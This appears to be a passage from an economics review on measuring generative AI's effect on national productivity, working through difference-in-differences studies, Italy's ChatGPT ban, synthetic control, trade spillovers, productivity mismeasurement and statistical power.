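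This design is more credible than a comparison of national adoption rates. Adoption can respond to growth, but a cable's landing date depends partly on engineering delays unrelated to the local economy. The regressions also include a separate constant for each country in each year, which removes anything the groups have in common, such as the effect of a national boom.

Hjort and Poulsen found that employment rose by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points more in connected areas, depending on the survey. *Connecting Africa to the digital fastlane* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, describes this as a 3 to 13 percent increase in the likelihood of having a job. Growth in skilled occupations drove the increase, but less educated people gained too.

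David Roodman disputes these findings in a comment with the same title, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Roodman, 2024). The main disagreement is over who had access to fast internet. Hjort and Poulsen counted people within about 560 metres of a fibre line as connected, and used those farther away, up to 11 kilometres, as the comparison group. But 51 million of Africa's 53 million broadband subscriptions in 2012 were wireless, and wireless signals could reach well beyond 560 metres.

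The location data are also too coarse for such a narrow zone. To protect privacy, one household survey shifts the recorded position of urban respondents by up to 2 kilometres and of most rural respondents by up to 5. In another survey, the Afrobarometer, 3G coverage was lower in the supposedly connected zone (52 percent) than in the comparison zone (69 percent).

Roodman corrected errors in the data, worked out the Afrobarometer respondents' locations again, and compared people within 11 kilometres of a line with those 11 to 22 kilometres away. The table gives the effect on employment in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

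| Survey | Original | Corrected data, same zones | Corrected data, wider zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household surveys, eight countries | 4.6 (1.4) | 3.0 (1.3) | 1.5 (1.4) |
| Afrobarometer, nine countries | 7.7 (3.6) | 0.6 (3.6) | 3.8 (4.6) |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 (0.8) | 2.5 (0.9) | −0.4 (1.0) |
| Weighted average | 3.6 (1.2) | 2.6 (0.7) | 0.4 (0.9) |

Correcting the data leaves a sizeable average effect, but widening the zones removes most of it. Roodman's wider zones match actual mobile coverage much better, though he accepts that no definition is conclusively right. However, under his definition, measured internet speeds did not clearly rise more in the inner zone than in the outer one after the cables arrived, so the two zones may have differed little in treatment. The final average therefore doesn't prove that fast internet creates no jobs, and its 95 percent confidence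 interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.2 points.

A second dispute concerns the finding that night-time brightness, a common sign of economic activity, rose 2 to 3 percent in connected areas. The data come from a series of satellites. A new one took over between 2009 and 2010, just as the cables were arriving, and total recorded light worldwide jumped by more than half. In nearly every country, connected areas became brighter in the data relative to comparison areas at the changeover, regardless of when the country's cable landed. Year effects can't remove a measurement change that affects bright and dark places differently.

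Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the original results from the published files. That supports the calculations but doesn't show whether the zones were correct. Even with correct zones, the original study would not measure the effect on national growth, because its constants for each country and year also remove any benefit that a cable brought to the whole country.

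### Visits to AI websites in 67 countries

Katz and Jung (2026), in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, make the most direct attempt to apply difference-in-differences to generative AI and national productivity. They use quarterly data on 67 countries up to mid-2025. Their technology indicator is the number of visits to six AI websites: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity.

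Almost every country had visits from the last quarter of 2022, which left no untreated group. Katz and Jung therefore count a country as treated once its visits pass a threshold and compare it with countries still below it. They use de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator, with output per worker as the outcome and capital per worker as a control.

| Visits per 100 inhabitants | Effect on output per worker (standard error) | 95% confidence interval | Pre-trend test (p-value) |
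|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% (7.0) | −4.7% to 22.7% | 0.624 |
| 75 | 5.7% (2.3) | 1.2% to 10.2% | 0.121 |
| 100 | 4.9% (2.5) | 0.0% to 9.8% | 0.993 |
| 125 | 2.5% (1.5) | −0.4% to 5.4% | 0.326 |

The second and third estimates are significant at the 5 percent level, and the last only at the 10 percent level. The pre-trend test checks whether productivity in the two groups was already diverging before treatment. None of the four tests showed a significant difference.

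The 50-visit threshold has the largest estimate, which is insignificant only because its standard error is three to five times as large as those at the other thresholds. The estimates fall as the threshold rises, but they should increase if AI needed a critical mass of users before it raised productivity. These results don't support Katz and Jung's suggestion that 50 visits were too few to produce significant gains.

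One possible reason for the decline is that the comparison group also uses AI. With a threshold of 125, a country with 120 visits per 100 people counts as untreated, so the method subtracts whatever that country has gained from AI. The decline could also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap so much.

The basis for the lowest threshold is also doubtful. Katz and Jung chose 50 visits to represent 10 percent of the population because the average ChatGPT user made about five visits in 2023. But the data are quarterly, so the threshold probably applies to quarterly visits. If so, the average user made 1.25 visits a quarter, and 50 visits would represent 40 percent of the population.

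A threshold also makes a gradual change look sudden. A country that moves from 74 to 76 visits becomes treated, although almost nothing has changed. The estimate should instead be judged against how much faster visits grew in the treated countries. If visits rose by 30 per 100 people in one group and by 15 in the other, the estimated effect of 5.7 percent would reflect about one extra visit per quarter for every seven people. An effect that large is hard to believe, even if visits also stand for other uses of AI, such as tools built into office software.

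### Why a country crosses the threshold

Growth can push a country across a threshold. Suppose AI has no effect and two countries would both have had 72 visits per 100 people, but an export boom in one raises its output per worker by 4 percent and its visits by 5 percent, to 75.6. That country crosses the 75-visit threshold, and the method attributes the 4 percent to AI.

This probably explains only a small part of the timing, because AI use has grown so fast. Where visits double every year, 5 percent more visits makes the crossing happen less than a month earlier.

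The larger concern is that the countries that cross first are probably mostly rich service economies, since AI use is closely related to income and office work. That leaves poorer countries as the comparison group. The sample includes both Singapore and Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, and its economy shrank and then recovered during the years of the study. Ukraine and Russia are also in the sample. Crises and recoveries of that size could bias the comparison by several percentage points in either direction.

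### A gain of 0.008 percent

The main part of Katz and Jung's article gives a very different figure. They estimate a production function, which is an equation for how much an economy produces from its capital K and labour L:

Y = A[αLᵖ + (1 − α)Kᵖ]^(1/p)

Here Y is GDP, A is overall productivity, α is the weight on labour, and p describes how easily capital and labour replace each other. L combines two groups of workers, such as those with only primary education and everyone else. AI multiplies the effective number of workers in each group by exp(δ × visits), so a positive δ means AI makes workers more productive.

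The estimates of δ are 0.25 for workers with primary education and 0.19 for the rest. From these, Katz and Jung calculate that AI raised GDP in the mean country by 0.008 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025. For a worker who produces $100,000 a year, that is an extra $8. The three significant difference-in-differences estimates would imply an extra $2,500 to $5,700 for the same worker.

Katz and Jung present the second method as a check on the first. Both give a positive effect, but the sizes differ by a factor of 300 to 700. One figure describes an average country and the other describes only countries above the threshold, which could explain at most part of the gap. A gain of 2.5 percent in just one of 67 countries would raise the average by 0.037 percent, more than four times the reported average.

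There are also good reasons to distrust the 0.008 percent:

- The article gives visits in millions, with a sample mean of 19.2. Taken literally, a δ of 0.25 then makes workers with primary education more than a hundred times as productive at the mean. The variable may have had another scale in the regressions, but the article doesn't mention one.
- The indicator is total visits rather than visits per person, so ten million visits count the same in Malta as in India.
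- The computer search for the best fit started with every δ at 0.2, and all 14 estimates in the article are between 0.16 and 0.25. Katz and Jung relaxed the stopping rule when the search had difficulty finishing. They repeated it from the estimated values with almost the same results, but those values were already close to 0.2.
- Country fixed effects alone should explain nearly all the variation in the logarithm of GDP over less than three years. The regressions for the AI period have an R² of only 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.997 for the earlier period.

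The last two points suggest the search may have stopped before reaching the best fit. If so, the figure is weak evidence that AI's effect is small. Katz and Jung consider it consistent with Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. But if that gain were spread evenly over the ten years, two and a half years would bring about 0.18 percent, more than twenty times the figure.

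### What a passed pre-trend test leaves open

A pre-trend test compares the two groups before treatment, but parallel trends is an assumption about how they would have grown afterwards without it. Two groups of countries can grow at the same rate until 2022 and then diverge because energy prices hurt one of them more.

The test can also miss a difference in growth that existed before treatment. Suppose productivity in the treated countries was already growing 0.5 percentage points faster per quarter than in the untreated countries, and the standard error of the difference was 1 point, which is smaller than any in Katz and Jung's table. A test based on one quarter's change would detect the difference only about 8 percent of the time. If the difference continued for a year after treatment, it would add 2 points to the estimated effect, which is most of the 2.5 percent that Katz and Jung found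 at the highest threshold.

In simulations based on 12 published studies, Jonathan Roth (2022) found that tests for different trends before treatment often miss differences large enough to cause serious bias. He also showed that relying on a passed test can make the bias worse. If productivity was already growing faster in the treated countries, the test is passed mainly when chance hides the difference, for example when their productivity happens to be unusually low in the last quarter before treatment. The effect is measured from that quarter, so the estimated gain is too large. Roth and colleagues call this pre-test bias.

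Rambachan and Roth (2023) proposed reporting how large a violation of parallel trends can be before the conclusion no longer holds. The researcher finds the largest quarter-to-quarter divergence between the groups before treatment, and assumes that later divergences not caused by the treatment were at most M times as large. If the largest earlier divergence was 0.8 points, the estimated effect after four quarters is 2.5 percent and M is 1, the bias could accumulate to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points in either direction. The true effect is then between −0.7 and 5.7 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The range excludes zero only if M is below 0.78.

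Katz and Jung report p-values for their pre-trend tests but not the size of the differences, so readers can't make this calculation for their results. The p-value of 0.993 at the 100-visit threshold could mean that the groups moved together or that the data were too noisy to reveal a difference.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Researchers can learn as much from a country losing a technology as from one gaining it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. The timing was unrelated to Italian growth, so the ban is a much cleaner source of variation than a threshold in website traffic.

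*Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban, using weekly activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Observing both the start and the end of the ban helps, because an unrelated Italian event would have to begin and end on the same dates to produce the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that the three countries may still have different kinds of developers.

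An earlier study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output had a sizeable drop but soon recovered. It attributes the recovery to users getting round the block, for instance through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Programmers also still had other AI tools. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), GitHub Copilot, which uses OpenAI's technology to suggest code, still worked in Italy.

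A simple comparison therefore understates ChatGPT's effect on its users' output. If half of them evaded the ban, output would fall by about half as much as under a complete block. A researcher who knew the share of users who lost access could use the ban as an instrument and divide the measured fall in output by that share.

We can learn little about GDP from the ban, however. Suppose that ChatGPT was raising Italian output by 0.1 percent in early 2023, which would have been a lot for a four-month-old product. Losing it completely for four weeks of a 13-week quarter would have lowered that quarter's GDP by 0.03 percent, far too little to detect in national accounts. Italy also restricted a large subsidy for home renovation that February, and with only one treated country, we can't separate the effects of the two policies.

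### Building a comparison country

When only one country is treated, researchers often use a synthetic control, a weighted average of untreated countries with weights chosen to reproduce the treated country's past. In the invented data below, a mix of 60 percent France and 40 percent Portugal matches Italy's growth exactly in both earlier years.

| Growth (%) | Italy | France | Portugal | 60/40 mix |
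|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Year 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Year 3 (treated) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The estimated effect is 1.1 − 1.4 = −0.3 points. Synthetic control can work here even though neither France nor Portugal had a path parallel to Italy's, which would make ordinary difference-in-differences fail. It assumes that the weights that matched Italy's past would also have matched its future without treatment, which is more plausible after a close match over many years than over two. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) combines the two methods so that the estimate is right if either this assumption or parallel trends holds.

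To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers usually repeat the analysis for each untreated country as if it had been treated. If Italy's gap is the largest among 21 countries, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With fewer than 19 comparison countries, the p-value can't be as low as 0.05.

A synthetic control still needs untreated countries. It suits the study of one country's ban on a technology because every other country keeps access and can serve as a comparison. It cannot estimate the effect of ChatGPT's launch using countries that all received ChatGPT, because the launch affected the comparison countries too.

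### Regional restrictions and supported languages

Some countries had little or no official access to ChatGPT for much longer than Italy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* lists China, Russia and North Korea as countries that had banned it earlier. A restriction that lasts for years could have a measurable effect on GDP, but these are poor comparison countries because their governments also control much else in their economies, and war and sanctions have shaped Russia's growth since 2022.

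China also has AI services of its own. Katz and Jung's traffic data include only one of them, DeepSeek, so China could count as untreated even though its firms use AI every day.

Companies sometimes delay a product in certain regions for legal reasons. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, reached the European Union in July 2023, about two months after most other countries. Such delays depend on regulation more than on growth, but Europeans could already use ChatGPT, so comparing the EU with those countries would measure only the effect of having a second chatbot for two months.

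Language is a more promising source of variation. Early models worked much better in English than in many other languages, and later models narrowed the gap. When a new model handles a language much better than earlier ones did, speakers of that language get better AI for reasons that usually have little to do with their country's current growth. However, AI companies may give priority to languages with large or fast-growing markets. Countries that share a language are also not independent cases, so twenty Spanish-speaking countries that get a better model on the same day are closer to one observation than to twenty.

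Comparing language regions within one country could avoid part of the problem. A researcher could compare German-speaking and Italian-speaking areas of Switzerland, which share national booms and policies, before and after a model improves in one of the languages. As with the African cables, the result would measure one area's gain relative to the other and leave out any benefit that the whole country shared.

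## Which effects of AI would a valid comparison of countries still miss?

If countries received AI by lottery, adoption would be unrelated to their economic prospects, institutions or skills. A comparison of countries would then correctly measure how much more heavy adopters gained than light ones, but not AI's total effect on growth.

### Gains that every country shares

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in every country, for example by speeding up scientific research whose results anyone can use. Suppose also that each percentage point of a country's own AI use adds another 0.02 points.

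| Country | AI use (%) | Shared gain | Gain from own use | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Average AI use is 20 percent and the average gain is 0.9 points. A regression with year effects correctly estimates the slope as 0.02, but the year effects absorb the 0.5 points that all countries share, along with every other worldwide influence on growth. Multiplying the slope by average use gives 0.4 points, less than half of the average gain.

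Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept. The regression recovers the slope of the line that relates growth to AI use, but not how far AI has raised the whole line. Benjamin Moll's lecture slides, *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, explain it with this equation:

yᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + γXₜ + εᵢₜ

For AI, yᵢₜ is a country's growth, xᵢₜ is its own AI use and Xₜ is average use across all countries. Averaging the equation over countries gives a total effect of β + γ for each point of average use. In the example, γ is 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, so the total effect of 20 points of average use is (0.02 + 0.025) × 20 = 0.9. But Xₜ is the same for every country in a given year, so the year effect absorbs γXₜ and the regression estimates only β.

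The shared effect can also be negative. Borrowing to build data centres might raise interest rates worldwide, or firms that use AI might take customers from firms abroad. If γ were −0.02, AI would add nothing to average growth, but the regression would still give a slope of 0.02, which would be read as a gain of 0.4 points.

Dropping the year effects would not help, because the estimate would then also reflect energy prices and other worldwide changes.

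Some economists have tried to recover the missing part for other questions. In *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) start from cases where a national shock is known to affect some regions more than others. If a rise in US government spending is larger in Virginia than in Wisconsin, a researcher can use differences between the two states to identify when such shocks occurred and how large they were, and then relate national output to those shocks.

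This method revealed little about the national effect of government spending when applied to annual data on US states. Applying it to quarterly data on counties, Matthes and colleagues found that stock-market wealth had large effects on national employment and wages. National AI data are more like the state data, since they are mostly annual. They also cover only a few years, in which AI use has risen almost without interruption, so it would be hard to tell AI shocks from anything else that grew in that time.

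*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) gives conditions under which the economy responds to extra private spending just as it does to extra government spending. Under those conditions, evidence on government spending can supply the missing intercept for private spending. AI also changes how much an economy can produce, and there is no similarly well-studied substitute for that change.

### When one country's AI changes another's growth

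AI in one country can also affect particular trading partners. Suppose country A adopts AI and gains 1 point of growth, while country B does not adopt but gains 0.3 points from A's cheaper software. Difference-in-differences then gives 0.7. As Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains, the full effect on the adopter is the difference-in-differences estimate plus the spillover onto the comparison group, here 0.7 + 0.3. If B instead lost 0.2 points because A's exporters took its customers, the estimate would be too high, at 1.2. Correcting the estimate requires knowing the spillover, and measuring that requires a country that A's adoption did not affect.

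Economists therefore turn to models of world trade. The OECD study *AI meets trade* first calculates how much AI will raise productivity in each industry:

productivity gain = 30% × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

In experiments on tasks such as coding and customer service, AI raised productivity by an average of 30 percent. In information technology services, AI could speed up about 52 percent of tasks, so a 40-percentage-point rise in adoption would raise productivity by 0.30 × 0.52 × 0.40, or about 6 percent.

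The study then puts these gains into a model of 76 countries and 45 industries, based on trade data for 2019. Prices, wages and trade adjust until supply again equals demand in every market. The model compares the world before and after AI but does not cover the years between, and it leaves out unemployment and the cost of producing AI.

| Scenario | Adoption follows the path of | AI capabilities | Extra annual income growth per person, OECD countries |
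|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity (23% after ten years) | Language models of 2023 | 0.03 to 0.4 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet (40%) | With additional software | 0.1 to 0.95 points |
| Rapid | Mobile phones (60%) | With additional software | 0.2 to 1.2 points |

These results are projections for the next decade, not measurements of what AI has done. They would be roughly half as large if the gain on each task were 15 percent instead of 30.

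In the medium scenario, countries that adopt AI slowly still gain from cheaper imports of AI-intensive services such as finance and software. These imports account for up to half of the total gain in some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries. But slow adopters also lose export sales to more productive competitors. When the study assumed that one country did not adopt AI while the others did, income growth in the median OECD country rose by only 0.03 points a year. The loss of competitiveness was particularly large for the United Kingdom and Israel, at about 0.2 points.

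If the model is right, trade spillovers would barely distort a comparison with a typical country that does not use AI. But part of the benefit would still be missing from the data, because growth regressions usually measure real GDP, which values output at constant prices, while the OECD study measures what people can buy with their income. If a fifth of a country's spending goes on imports and AI abroad makes them 5 percent cheaper, residents can buy about 1 percent more, although the country produces no more than before.

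Countries can also learn to use AI from their suppliers. When the study assumed that this learning is about six times as strong as patent evidence suggests, Mexico's projected gain tripled. A growth regression would attribute that gain to Mexico's own adoption, although much of that adoption would not have happened without AI use in the United States.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to project that AI will raise world GDP by 1.3 to almost 4 percent over a decade, and US GDP by 1.9 to 5.6 percent. The projected gains are up to twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. But the model assumes that AI raises productivity more in countries with better infrastructure, skills and institutions, so this result isn't independent evidence that such countries gain more.

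### Gains that arrive late or never enter GDP

National accounts record the cost of retraining staff and redesigning work around a new technology, but mostly do not count the result as investment. For example, a firm's employees might spend 4 percent of their time on reorganisation for two years. In the third year they return to their normal work, and the new methods raise output by 6 percent.

| Year | Measured output | Value of reorganisation work | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
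|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 100 | −4% | 0% |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 10.4% | 6% |

In a study that ended in year 2, AI would appear to have reduced productivity. A study that covered only years 2 and 3 would overstate the gain. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the shape of the measurement error, which starts negative and later turns positive. After counting unmeasured investment related to computers and software, they estimated that US productivity was 15.9 percent higher than official figures at the end of 2017.

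The error also differs between countries. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, studied listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020. If investors valued a dollar of software at two dollars, they treated the second dollar as unmeasured investment in training and reorganisation. They then calculated the error in productivity growth as:

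measured growth − true growth = θ[gₐ − (gᵤ − gₖ)]

Here θ is the share of output that goes into the unmeasured investment, gₐ is measured productivity growth, gᵤ is the growth of that investment and gₖ is the growth of capital. If θ is 5 percent, gₐ is 1 percent, gᵤ is 22 percent and gₖ is 2 percent, the error is 0.05 × (1 − (22 − 2)), so measured productivity growth is about 0.95 percentage points too low. The error is largest when the unmeasured investment is growing fast, as it might be early in an AI boom.

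By this method, official figures understated US productivity growth by as much as 1.6 points in 2019. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and close to zero in Japan for most of the period.

Such differences can bias a regression even if adoption is random. Suppose one country's AI adoption rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, and this raises its true growth by 0.2 points. If reorganisation lowers its measured growth by 0.4 points and the other country has no such error, AI appears to reduce growth by 0.2 points.

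The exact figures from Bounfour and colleagues are uncertain. Investors may value a firm highly because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic, and the method counts the extra value as investment too. Where a country's estimate was implausibly low or insignificant, Bounfour and colleagues replaced it with the estimate for all five countries. They also chose the lags in their GMM regressions to pass the Hansen and AR(2) tests, which makes those tests less informative, as in Gonzales's study.

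Economists disagree about whether the United States has reached the later part of the curve. According to the news site The Decoder, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the country is entering a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, is sceptical of America's apparent productivity boom. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. This measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. CSIS thinks firms were mainly reducing the surplus staff they had kept through the pandemic.

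The adjusted figure does not settle the dispute, because it also leaves out unmeasured investment. But the J-curve can explain weak productivity as the result of current investment and strong productivity as the return on earlier investment, so neither is good evidence for it unless the investment is measured separately.

Some benefits of AI never enter GDP. If someone stops paying an accountant $200 and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200, even if the chatbot does the job equally well. Brynjolfsson and co-authors have proposed a measure called GDP-B, which would include the value consumers get from free services. This problem mainly concerns households, since a firm that uses a free chatbot still sells its products at a price.

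### What does an AI indicator measure?

How countries rank in AI use can depend on which uses are counted. According to figures in *AI meets trade*, about 14 percent of European firms and 9 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose in 2024. For core operations such as producing goods and services, 3 percent of European firms and 4 percent of American firms used it.

For countries without comparable surveys, the study predicted adoption from infrastructure, skills and innovation. It predicted a core use rate of 0.04 percent in India. Other surveys suggested that adoption in India was about 50 percent higher than in the United States, so most of the study's discussion used an alternative figure of 9.3 percent, more than 200 times as high.

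Readiness can also be a poor guide to actual use. The IMF, relying partly on measures of preparedness, projects that low-income countries will gain roughly half as much as advanced economies. But *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is only about a tenth of that in high-income countries. The paper suggests that a lack of electricity or basic literacy may prevent AI use altogether, which an average of many indicators can hide.

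A rise in any of these indicators can have causes other than wider use of AI:

| Indicator | Another possible reason for a rise |
|---|---|
| Company usage data | People switched from a competitor's product |
| Surveys of firms | The survey began to count more kinds of software as AI |
| Patents | Firms sought legal protection for more of their inventions |
| Readiness indexes | The government published an AI strategy |

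AI technology is also changing. According to the OECD study, the language models of 2023 could speed up between 20 percent of tasks in India and 40 percent in Luxembourg. With additional software built on those models, the range was just over 30 to 60 percent. A percentage point of adoption could therefore have about 50 percent more effect than before, though the survey figure would be the same.

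A regression with country fixed effects can completely miss the growth that comes from better AI models. If they raise the effect of each percentage point of AI use from 0.02 to 0.03, growth rises by 0.1 points in a country with 10 percent use and by 0.3 points in one with 30 percent. But if AI use stays constant in both countries, it has no within-country variation, so the regression cannot attribute any of the extra growth to AI. A coefficient estimated on data from 2021–2025 would also be too low for later years if models improved after 2025.

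### How large an effect could 38 countries reveal?

There may also be too few countries to detect a realistic effect. Suppose a researcher has data on 38 countries, the number in the OECD. Unexplained growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and AI use has one of 10 points. For an effect measured per 10 points of AI use, the standard error is:

1.5 / √38 = 0.243

An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Since estimates vary by chance, a true effect of exactly that size would give a significant result only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, known as 80 percent power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

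(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.243 = 0.68

The smallest effect that the researcher can reliably detect is therefore 0.68 points of annual growth for every 10 points of AI use.

An instrument raises the smallest detectable effect further because it uses only part of the variation in adoption. If it explains 20 percent of that variation, the standard error rises to 0.243 / √0.20 = 0.544 and the smallest detectable effect to about 1.5 points. Its first-stage F would be only 9, so even 1.5 points is somewhat optimistic.

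The OECD's medium scenario suggests that the true effect is much smaller. Its largest gain is 0.95 points a year, for a roughly 40-point rise in adoption in the leading countries. That is about 0.24 points per 10 points of adoption, and detecting it reliably would take about 300 countries. Growth averaged over a decade varies less than annual growth, but even if its unexplained part had a standard deviation of 1 point, the smallest detectable effect with 38 countries would be 0.45 points.

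Extra years of data from the same countries add less power than the same number of independent observations would, because a country's results in different years are correlated. Five years of data give 190 observations. If the correlation between any two years is 0.9 for AI use and 0.5 for unexplained growth, these are equivalent to about 68 independent observations, and the smallest detectable effect is 0.51. Adding country fixed effects raises it to 0.76, because they remove 90 percent of the variation in AI use but only half of the variation in unexplained growth. Noise in the AI indicator would reduce power further by biasing the estimated effect toward zero.

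When power is low, the estimates that reach significance are usually too large. In a single cross-section, the smallest significant positive estimate is 1.96 × 0.243 = 0.48 points. If the true effect is 0.2 points, as in the example with the shared gain, a study can find a significant positive effect only if chance makes its estimate more than twice the true size.

| True effect: 0.2 points | Ordinary regression | With the instrument |
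|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant estimate | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| Chance of a significant result | 13% | 7% |
| Average size of significant estimates | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign | 2% | 15% |

(The average ignores the sign of the estimates.)

The ordinary regression's estimates still average 0.2 over all possible samples, so the method is not biased. The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results, which researchers are more likely to write up and journals to publish. In Katz and Jung's study of AI websites, for instance, the estimate at the 75-visit threshold had to exceed 4.5 percent to be significant, however small the true effect was.

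An insignificant result is equally hard to interpret. If the true effect were 0.2 points, the ordinary regression would find no significant effect 87 percent of the time. Even an estimate of zero would rule out only effects above 0.48 points for every 10 points of AI use. For a 40-point rise in adoption, that limit is 1.9 points of growth a year, twice the largest gain in the OECD's medium scenario.

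## Can firm and industry studies supply the national effect?

Firms and industries give researchers far more observations than countries do. With 38 countries, the smallest effect a researcher could reliably detect was 0.68 points of annual growth for every 10 points of AI use, or 6.8 points for a move from no use to full use. Suppose instead that the data cover 12,000 firms, 30 percent of them use AI, and annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 30 points across firms. The smallest detectable difference between users and non-users is then:

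(1.96 + 0.84) × 30 / √(12,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 1.7 points

This is a quarter of the cross-country figure, even though firms' results vary far more than countries' do. Comparing firms within one country also holds constant that country's courts, taxes and national booms.

Comparing firms does not hold fixed the other differences between them. Better firms adopt more AI, which is why controls removed most of the adopters' productivity advantage in the OECD data. Reverse causation is also a problem in firm studies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) warns that large American companies may adopt AI because they expect demand to rise. It compares each company with itself over time and with others in the same sector and year, but does not treat the estimates as causal.

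### When one firm's gain is another's loss

Even a perfect experiment on firms could give the wrong estimate of AI's effect on a country. Suppose an economy consists of two firms of equal size, A and B, and only A uses AI. Both keep the same number of workers.

| What AI does for firm A | A's sales per worker | B's sales per worker | Difference between the firms | National output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
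| Better advertising wins customers from B | +4% | −4% | 8% | no change |
| A makes 4% more and sells it at the old price | +4% | no change | 4% | +2% |
| A makes 4% more and cuts its price by 4% | about 0 | no change | about 0 | +2% |

In the first row, comparing the two firms shows a large gain that the country does not have. In the last row, the comparison misses a real gain because customers receive it through lower prices. National accounts would record that gain because they measure output at constant prices. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, found that AI raised productivity and profitability in Italian firms, and that adopters expected smaller increases in their own prices. Sales figures could therefore understate what those firms add to output.

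A firm's gain can also come at the expense of its suppliers or the rivals it hires from. If a firm replaces a translation agency with a chatbot, its value added per worker rises while the agency loses business. If a firm hires a rival's best engineers, the rival's loss offsets part of the firm's gain.

Firm-level and national effects can differ widely, as employment data from Denmark show. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters' employment had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier trend than non-adopters' had. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, mainly because they hired less.

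Yet employment in the Danish economy hardly changed, because the shrinking adopters had too few workers to affect the total. If such firms employed 3 percent of the workforce, for example, an 11 percent shortfall would equal about 0.3 percent of national employment. The national effect would be smaller still if some of the people they did not hire found work elsewhere. Industries more exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption.

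### What executives and workers report

Researchers can ask executives directly about AI's effects. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

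The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent (2.25 percent in the United States), or just under half a point a year. They also predicted 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer jobs, which together imply a productivity gain of about 1.5 percent, so the forecasts are at least consistent. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

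Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are a good source of forecasts because AI is changing too fast to extrapolate from the past, and no outside forecaster knows how it will affect every kind of business. Executives know their own firms' plans, but each answers for only one firm, and the forecasts may include customers the firm hopes to win from its rivals. Adding up such forecasts would count gains that cannot all happen.

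Self-reports are good evidence of whether firms use AI and whether managers have noticed a change, but weaker evidence of the size of an effect. If a firm's sales per employee normally vary by 10 percent from year to year, its managers could easily miss a gain of 1 percent. But even if all of the remaining 11 percent of firms had gained 5 percent, the average gain would be only 0.55 percent, so a large average effect before 2026 is hard to reconcile with these answers.

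Light use is one likely reason. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 euro-area firms in 2025 found that around 70 percent used AI but only 7 percent described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Overall, productivity did not differ significantly between users and non-users.

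Workers report larger benefits. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and six European countries how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week without generative AI. About 37 percent of American workers had used it that week, and these users reported saving 6.1 percent of their hours on average. With non-users counted as saving no time, the average reported saving was 2.3 percent of all hours, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 percent in the European countries.

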